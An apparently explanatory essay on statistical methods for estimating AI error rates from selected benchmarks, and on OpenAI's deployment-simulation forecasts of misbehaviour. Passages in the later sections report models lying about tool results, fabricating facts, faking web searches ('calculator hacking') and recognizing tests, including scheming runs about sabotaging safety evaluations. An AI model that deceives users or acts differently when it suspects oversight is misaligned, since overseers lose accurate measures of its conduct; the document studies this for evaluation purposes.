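An evaluator who cares only about the pool rate should test mostly discards. Testing 680 benchmark items and 500 discards takes 1,180 tests, and the same number of requests drawn at random from the whole pool would give a slightly smaller standard error, about 0.6 points. The best split, called Neyman allocation, tests each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores, which here means about 170 benchmark items and 1,010 discards. The combined method makes sense when she has to test the whole benchmark anyway, because then only the discards require extra tests.

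The benchmark's builder needs to have kept the discarded items, or at least a random sample of them. A random sample of 2,000, along with the total number screened, would be enough for most purposes. The retained discards need the same protection from leakage as any private holdout.

### Weighting each error by its inclusion probability

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a more general correction in 1952. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of item i and N is the size of the pool, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

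(1/N) × the sum of eᵢ/πᵢ over the items in the benchmark.

An item with a 2% chance of inclusion represents 50 items like it, so a failure on it counts 50 times. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased. Item i is in the benchmark with probability πᵢ and contributes eᵢ/πᵢ when it is, so its average contribution is eᵢ, the same as if the evaluator had tested the whole pool.

In the example, hard requests have an inclusion probability of 0.5 and easy ones 0.02. These are the expected results:

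| | Hard items failed | Easy items failed | Weighted failures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | 250 | 3.6 | 250 × 2 + 3.6 × 50 = 680 | 6.8% |
| New model | 150 | 3.6 | 150 × 2 + 3.6 × 50 = 480 | 4.8% |

Both estimates match the pool error rates. The evaluator must use fresh draws here as well. If the evaluator reused the screening model's recorded failures, the 500 hard items would count as 1,000 failures and the 180 easy ones as 9,000, and the estimated error rate would be 100%.

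The weights also reduce the effect of faulty items on the estimate. In the earlier variant with 100 faulty requests, even a perfect model would have a 13% error rate on the benchmark. Every faulty item has an inclusion probability of one, so together they add only 100/10,000, or one percentage point, to the weighted estimate.

The main difficulty is that the inclusion probabilities are unknown, because the builder saw only one response to each request. Ten more responses from the screening model would not be enough to estimate them reliably. A request with a 2% error probability will produce no errors in ten responses 82% of the time, which would give an estimated inclusion probability of zero and an infinite weight.

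If the screening model is still available, the evaluator can use an unbiased alternative. For each benchmark item that the new model fails, she samples the screening model on that item until it fails again and counts the draws. If the screening model fails the item with probability p, the count averages 1/p, which is the weight she needs. In the example, this takes about 480 extra draws in total and raises the standard error from about 1.0 to 1.4 points.

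It is better for the builder to set the inclusion probabilities herself. She could keep every request that the model failed and a random 5% of those it passed. The failures would then have a weight of 1 and the sampled passes a weight of 20, whatever the model's error probabilities are. Sampling the discards is therefore a special case of Horvitz-Thompson weighting in which the builder chooses the inclusion probabilities.

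### Items with no chance of inclusion, or almost none

Suppose the old model never fails the 9,000 easy requests, so the benchmark contains only about 500 hard items. The new model fails 150 of them, each with a weight of 2, so the estimate is 300/10,000, or 3.0%. The true rate is still 4.8%, because the new model also fails 180 easy requests that could never have entered the benchmark.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives the size of this error for a closely related estimator. The estimate is too low by the total error on the items that had no chance of selection, divided by N. Here that is 180/10,000, or 1.8 points, which is the whole gap between 3.0% and 4.8%. The standard error is only about 0.2 points, so the estimate looks precise even though it is about eight standard errors too low.

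A tiny inclusion probability satisfies the formal condition but is hardly better in practice. Suppose the old model fails each easy request once in 10,000 tries. About 98% of benchmarks built this way will contain no easy item that the new model also fails, and their estimates will again be close to 3.0%. The other 2% or so will contain one such item, whose weight of 10,000 raises the estimate to about 103%. The average over all benchmarks is exactly 4.8%, so the method is unbiased, but any one evaluator will almost certainly get a misleading answer.

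Capping the weights prevents the absurd results but brings back the bias. Keeping a random sample of the passes avoids both problems because it gives every item a minimum probability of selection. If the builder keeps 5% of the passes, no weight exceeds 20. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a similar change to rules that always pick the item judged most useful, which is to choose an item uniformly at random instead with a small fixed probability.

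### Active testing

With the same mathematics, an evaluator who can roughly predict which items a model will fail can deliberately sample those items more often and correct for it afterwards. This may give a more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size.

Concentrating on failures as heavily as a failure-selected benchmark does is counterproductive, however. These are three ways of choosing about 680 items to estimate the new model's 4.8%, all with Horvitz-Thompson weights:

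| How items enter | Hard items | Easy items | Standard error (points) | Random items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68 | 612 | 0.83 | 680 |
| Old model failed one draw | 500 | 180 | 0.98 | 500 |
| Probability proportional to the square root of the new model's error probability | 205 | 475 | 0.69 | 985 |

The second row has too few easy items, each with a weight of 50. The square-root rule in the third row minimizes the variance for right-or-wrong scoring, but it requires the error probabilities the evaluator is trying to find, so in practice she uses a prediction of them instead.

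Active testing makes these choices one at a time, and each choice can depend on the results so far. The overall inclusion probability of an item then becomes very hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues avoid having to calculate it with an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which uses only the probability of each pick at the moment the evaluator made it. If she tests M of N items and picks the m-th from those remaining with probability qₘ, the estimate is

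(v₁e₁ + … + v_M e_M)/M, where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Just before her m-th pick, the evaluator knows the errors on the items she has tested. The error on the next item, divided by that item's probability of being picked, is an unbiased estimate of the total error on the untested items. Adding the known errors to this estimate and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the pool error rate at every step. LURE is a weighted average of these M estimates, so it is also unbiased.

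When every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the plain average. If the evaluator plans to test 500 of 10,000 items, her first pick has a weight of 0.24 if it was five times as likely as under uniform random choice, and 4.8 if it was one-fifth as likely. Every untested item must have some chance of being picked at each step.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Llama 2 and Gemma 3. A second model, called a surrogate, used a few labelled examples to predict the answers to the other items. The evaluator was more likely to request a correct label for an item if those predictions suggested a large loss. On four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling in the median case, which is roughly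 equivalent to needing a third fewer labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target model ten times its size.

Berrada and colleagues estimated log loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the correct answer. A confident mistake can have a very large log loss, but right-or-wrong scoring counts every mistake as 1, so the saving may not carry over to error rates.

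Active testing clearly failed in only one case, and wrong labels were the cause. With the 70-billion-parameter surrogate, it did poorly on a film-review dataset for one version of the target model. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 items with the highest losses had incorrect labels. Removing all 136 solved the problem, but it also changed the pool, since a third of them were correctly labeled and just hard for the model.

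### When large weights cancel the savings

Most current evaluations ask a model to write out an answer instead of choosing a category. On four benchmarks of this kind, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that two adapted versions of LURE never beat random sampling. The surrogate is sometimes confident about an item that the target model gets wrong. That item is then unlikely to be selected, and if it is, its large weight dominates the estimate. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty did not help.

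Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with group weights:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning. Questions with ten matching answers form one group.
3. She gives each group a number of labels based on its size and the smaller model's uncertainty, with at least one label for every group.
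4. She picks questions at random within each group, scores the target model on them, and averages the group error rates in proportion to group size.

An item's inclusion probability is simply the number of labels in its group divided by the group's size, so the evaluator knows it exactly. The estimate is unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor guide to difficulty, in which case the method just saves less. Liu and colleagues compared how many labels each method needed for the same squared error:

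| Benchmark | Target model | Random sampling | Grouped sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The savings are modest partly because the method limits how unevenly it samples. Its formula adds a constant to each group's uncertainty, so it samples the least predictable group at most 1.67 times as heavily as the most predictable one, which keeps the weights close together. In a further test on MMLU-Redux, the method lowered the squared error by 16.3% on average. An ideal allocation across the same groups, based on the target model's true variability in each, would have lowered it by 17.2%, so there was little left to gain with these groups.

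The percentages also don't show whether the estimate is precise enough to use. An error rate of 10% estimated from 30 GPQA-Diamond questions would have a standard error of about 5 points, and using 22 well-chosen questions only matches that precision. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Liu and colleagues did not test open-ended responses, where grading mistakes would add to the error.

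### Importance sampling for rare failures

The potential savings are much larger when failures are very rare, because nearly all of a random sample is then uninformative. Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution in which failures are more common, and multiplies each result by

w = (probability of the case in normal use)/(probability of the case in the test).

The average of w × e over the test cases is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in normal use, provided that every case in which the system can fail has some chance of being tested.

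*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early application to machine learning, tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so its own falls were too rare to reveal its weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a predictor on earlier, less reliable versions of the same agent, then ran the final agent more often from starting positions with a higher predicted risk of failure.

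They counted how many runs it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs compared with 11,000 for random testing, about 14 times fewer. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000, or 34 times fewer. The reduction was larger for finding a single failure, which took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate is harder because the runs have to cover all the weaknesses in the right proportions, not just find one.

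Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the agents from starting positions that had caused failures during training, which is close to testing a language model on a benchmark of old failures. This was often an efficient way to find failures, but it found none for one humanoid agent. That agent could still fall, but it had learned to handle the old positions.

If the predictor misses some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low but occasionally far too high, as in the example with a weight of 10,000. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test and relying on it if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

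Recent work applies the method to a language model's responses instead of test items. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular request. They sampled responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

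Such small probabilities matter if many people send the same request. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

The method estimates the error probability on one item. Averaging over the 313 requests gives an accurate error rate for those requests, which is the narrowest reading of a benchmark score, but does not correct for how they were chosen. That choice matters a lot. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's error probability by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internals to build the altered copy. The five models in these tests were small and openly available.

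### A few trusted labels and many automatic ones

For many safety tests, collecting responses takes little effort and grading them reliably takes a lot. A language model can grade every response, but its mistakes bias the error rate, while a small set of human grades is unbiased but noisy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this trade-off and ways to combine the two. One of them is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the automatic error rate over all the responses and adds the average difference between human and automatic grades on a random subset:

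estimate = (automatic rate on all N) + (human rate on n − automatic rate on the same n).

Suppose the new model answers all 10,000 requests. An automatic judge catches 90% of the failures and also flags 3% of the acceptable responses, so it reports an error rate of 7.2%. When humans grade a random 500 of the same responses, the error rate they find averages 2.4 points lower than the judge's. Subtracting this difference from 7.2% gives an estimate that averages 4.8%, the true rate, and the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how often the judge is wrong.

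The standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with just under 1.0 for the 500 human grades alone. It is possible to do better by giving the judge less influence. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the two automatic rates by a number λ:

estimate = (human rate on n) + λ × (automatic rate on all N − automatic rate on the same n).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to roughly 0.7 points. With the judge's help, the 500 human grades then give about the same precision as 1,000 human grades alone.

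The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the evaluator fixes λ in advance. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, note that choosing λ from the same labels introduces a bias that disappears as the number of labels grows. They also show that a poor judge can increase the variance. If the automatic and trusted errors vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance only if their correlation is above one-half, and λ = 0.5 only if it is above one-quarter. With the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation.

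Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's errors but not for how the human-graded items were chosen. Suppose humans grade only the new model's responses to the 680 old failures. The model fails a much larger share of these than of the whole pool, so the judge's missed failures almost balance its false alarms, and the correction is less than 0.1 points. Applying that correction to the whole pool gives an estimate of 7.1% instead of 4.8%. The human grades must come from a random sample of the pool, or the evaluator must weight them using their inclusion probabilities.

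The same applies when she sends suspicious-looking responses to the human graders first. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues relax this assumption by combining prediction-powered inference with LURE. They subtract λ × (the automatic error on the item − the average automatic error) from each trusted error before applying the LURE weight. Because the subtracted terms average zero over the pool, the estimate stays unbiased for a fixed λ. The combined method was more accurate than earlier methods in their tests on images and tables of data, but how much it would save on language models is not yet known.

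### Ability scales and boundary-seeking tests

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, takes a different approach. It fits a statistical model of how ability and difficulty produce right answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A common extension multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value a, which measures how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. Once many models have answered the items, an evaluator can place a new model on the same scale using only some of the items. An item is most informative about ability when the model has about an even chance of passing it, so the evaluator can choose each item to match her current estimate of the model's ability.

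Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this with difficulties and discriminations fitted to the results of 102 language models. They evaluated six other models throughout training. On MMLU, the method produced steadier scores than random sampling and better predictions of how models would rank on a related benchmark, with fifty times fewer items. It also gives little weight to items with low discrimination, many of which were mislabeled.

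Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, extend the idea to safety, with separate scales for refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and resisting pressure to agree with a user. They sampled 40 responses per item from each of nine reference models and kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing items, they search for combinations of requests and added complications that the model passes about half the time.

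On items tuned in this way, every model has an error rate near 50%, safe or unsafe. The result is a position on the scale, which is useful for comparing models that answered different questions. To convert that position into an error rate for the whole pool, the evaluator must know the difficulty of every item in the pool and trust the formula to predict how the model does on items it was never given.

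The 10,000 requests show how that can go wrong. Suppose she fits the difficulties to the old model, which fails 50% of hard requests and 2% of easy ones. A boundary-seeking test will use mostly hard requests, since each gives about 13 times as much information about ability at that level. The new model fails only 30% of them, so its estimated ability is 0.85 higher than the old model's. The Rasch model then predicts that it will fail 0.9% of the easy requests, for a pool error rate of 3.8%. But the new model still fails 2% of the easy requests, so its true pool error rate is 4.8%. Testing more hard requests would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. OpenAI extrapolates in the same way when it divides its fairness score by ten, but uses a single ratio instead of a fitted curve.

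A random sample of easy requests can test the prediction, but it may have to be large. On 500 random discards, the fitted model predicts about 12 failures and the true average is 17 or 18, so chance could easily hide the difference. If the new model also had the fault that makes it always fail 500 easy requests, the sample would contain about 43 failures, and the evaluator would see that the scale can't be trusted.

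## How well failure-based tests predict failure rates in deployment

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users. The pool is every conversation the model will have after release. Nobody can sample from it in advance, so the developer can only forecast the rate, release the model and compare the forecast with the observed rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared forecasts from a random sample of ordinary conversations with forecasts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

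### Deployment Simulation

The random-sample method is called Deployment Simulation. When a new model X is due to replace a released model Y, it has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
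5. After release, run the same graders on X's real conversations.

The target error rate is the share of X's replies in deployment that a grader would flag. Each regenerated reply is a new sample from X, and conversations that Y handled well are as likely to be included as those it handled badly. The forecast would be unbiased if X's users sent the same messages as Y's and the simulated setting worked exactly like ChatGPT, but neither condition quite holds. Y also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the simulation doesn't capture how users would adapt to X. However, simulating several turns brought no clear benefit in preliminary experiments.

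Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others cover deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow this use of their data, so the rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

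### Turning a selected test into a rate

The rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, the name OpenAI's system cards give to tests on the Production Benchmarks. To convert the results into forecasts for ordinary traffic, Williams and colleagues took the test failure rate x and the production rate q of three earlier models in each category and fitted the line

log q = α log x + β.

This is the same as q = e^β × x^α. OpenAI's fairness score, which divides a test result by ten, is the special case in which α is 1 and e^β is one-tenth. The fit is more flexible because it estimates both values from real traffic. Any such conversion needs evidence from outside the benchmark, but that evidence helps only if the relationship stays the same for the next model. Three data points are also barely enough to check a line with two unknowns.

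These are four of the nine categories, with production rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Test failures: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 | Production: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 | Test failures: GPT-5.4 | Forecast from the fit | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1%, 29.4%, 19.0% | 32.0, 70.4, 56.0 | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.4%, 6.6%, 3.9% | 69.4, 53.0, 88.7 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
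| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4%, 16.3%, 7.7% | 31.0, 23.6, 13.2 | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

For sexual content, the fitted line predicts a lower failure rate in deployment for models that fail the test more often, because GPT-5.2 failed least often on the test and most often with real users. The relationship is also reversed for violent wrongdoing.

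In the nonviolent category, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the test fell from 7.7% to zero, while its production failure rate fell by only about 14%. This pattern would appear if the developer had fixed the known failures and little else, but the figures are not enough to establish that this happened. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers added half a failure to each count. The forecast of 0.7 therefore depends on that adjustment and on extending the line far below any earlier score. For extremism, every model scored zero, so the test provides almost no information for predicting production failure rates.

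### Rises and falls

The most widely quoted result is that simulation correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The 13 cases are those, across nine categories and three launches, in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremism, where it predicted no change because both models had scored zero. Counting these as wrong is fair to a developer who needs a forecast, but it is a poor measure of the baseline's accuracy when it does predict a change. Excluding them, the baseline was right in 7 of 10 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for the other method.

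Simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all five would favor the same method about 6% of the time. Excluding extremism leaves only two disagreements, which would favor the same method half the time. The cases also aren't independent, because a high rate for GPT-5.1 can produce both a rise at one launch and a fall at the next. When the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

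### Estimates of the rate itself

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues planned a stricter test. If a forecast gives a probability p to a misbehaviour, and the graders flag K of N replies, its penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N.

On average, predicting the true rate gives the lowest penalty. Simulation had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. To test the average difference, the researchers reversed the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave simulation an advantage at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.047). Sexual content, nonviolent wrongdoing and extremism account for 97% of simulation's total advantage. In all three, the fit either had the wrong slope or started from a score of zero, so the advantage reflects poor conversion as much as good simulation.

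The other baseline needs no testing, because it assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories but did not do better on average (p = 0.66). It beat this baseline by the most on lying about tools. The rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies, and simulation had forecast 198.2. It lost by the most on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue. Simulation forecast 127.2, but the actual rate was 322.3, much closer to the baseline's forecast of 267.7, which was GPT-5.2's rate.

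Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this split depends on the outcome, which the developer does not know before release. It also guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

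Over 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the baseline of reusing GPT-5.2's rates does about as well for GPT-5.4's 20 categories. The published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the baseline, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both. Common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% but not that simulation failed to beat this baseline.

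### What the preregistration protects

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and tests in advance, so they cannot adjust them to fit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. They then found two mistakes that had made simulation look better than it was: one in the Challenging Prompts fit, and one in a GPT-5.2 rate that they had copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

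| Forecasts | Better than no change | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, results unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The researchers were right to correct the mistakes, but they say the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts they made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

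OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast 20.1 hateful replies per 100,000, down from 27.1 for GPT-5.2, and concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. By the study's later measurements, the rate rose from 17.8 for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The two figures for GPT-5.2 differ, so the measurement methods clearly changed in between. The revised simulation predicted the rise, partly because it compared simulations of the two models, which cancels errors that affect both.

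### Old conversations or an unrealistic environment

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Let A be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, B the rate when it answers its own conversations in the simulation, and C its real rate. Then

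A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B share the same model and environment, so A/B is the error from the change in conversations. B and C share the same model and kind of conversation, so B/C is the error from the environment. These errors can offset each other. If the old conversations halve the estimate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will look perfect despite both errors.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without environment error, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 supports this: when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2.

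Tools are a harder problem because they depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For internal coding work, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then used a second model to judge which runs were real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, where guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one judge, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge.

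Errors caused by changes in users' conversations will be harder to remove. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that. Using only the most recent conversations should help, but they won't include the new requests people make once a model can do something new.

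### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, slightly better than chance.

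A uniform sample of WildChat gives an unbiased estimate for WildChat's own users, but whether it also describes current ChatGPT users depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and production rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat's old and mostly short conversations.

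Outsiders also lack access to most models' private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error in the deception categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked those 11 almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may partly reflect general quality, and agreement on a ranking does not validate either method's failure rates. They also warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly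 changed the order, but both judges could share the same preference.

### Tests that models recognize

Item selection is not the only reason a test can misrepresent normal use. A model may behave differently because it recognizes the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor read the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being overseen or scored:

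| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but in only 0.5% of conversations that it recognizes as tests. Even if an evaluator sampled the items perfectly, weighted them by their inclusion probabilities and took a thousand fresh draws on each, her estimate would still settle at 0.5%. These corrections change which items count and by how much, but not how the model behaves on them, so the only remedy is a test that looks like ordinary use.

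The size of this bias is still unknown. The first column shows what the model can recognize when asked, not what it notices unprompted, and recognizing an AIME problem may not change the model's answer. The monitor often classified thoughts about oversight as affecting decisions in the scheming and cheating tests, but Williams and colleagues did not run the same items with and without signs of a test. Some totals also depend mostly on a single test. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was undergoing an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming runs, and nearly all of those runs came from one large set about sabotaging safety evaluations.

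Challenging Prompts probably did not do worse than simulation because models recognized they were being tested. Those prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI notes that its tests drawn from production traffic do not have this problem. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models say they suspect a test more often in real use than in simulation, and this may be because failing tools are one thing that makes them suspicious.

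### Graders, rare failures and later forecasts

Comparing forecasts with failure rates measured after release cannot detect a mistake that the graders make in both. Some of the tracked rates are around 5 in 100,000. If a grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate. The two will then agree closely even though most of the flagged replies are acceptable. People could find these false alarms by rereading a sample of flagged replies, but finding missed failures would mean reading a great many unflagged ones. OpenAI had validated these graders for its system cards, but it also supplied the models, the conversations and the forecasts, so a check by outsiders with access to the private data would carry more weight.

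Uniform sampling also has trouble with rare failures. The forecast of 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000 rests on two or three flagged replies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Importance sampling could extend the range, but not to requests that only a new tool makes possible, because old conversations don't contain them. Adversarial tests are still necessary for rare, severe failures.

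The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out new problems occurring in more than roughly 3 in 100,000 conversations. The evidence that the audit works is a single case, calculator hacking, which was relatively common in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have caught before that model's release.

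OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, predicting that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful mental-health replies. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so either change could be a false alarm. Reviewing the system card in *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the move from difficult prompts to production traffic, arguing that typical behaviour matters more for most of these categories. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer could make such checks possible by keeping a copy of the old simulation and graders and running them once more after release.
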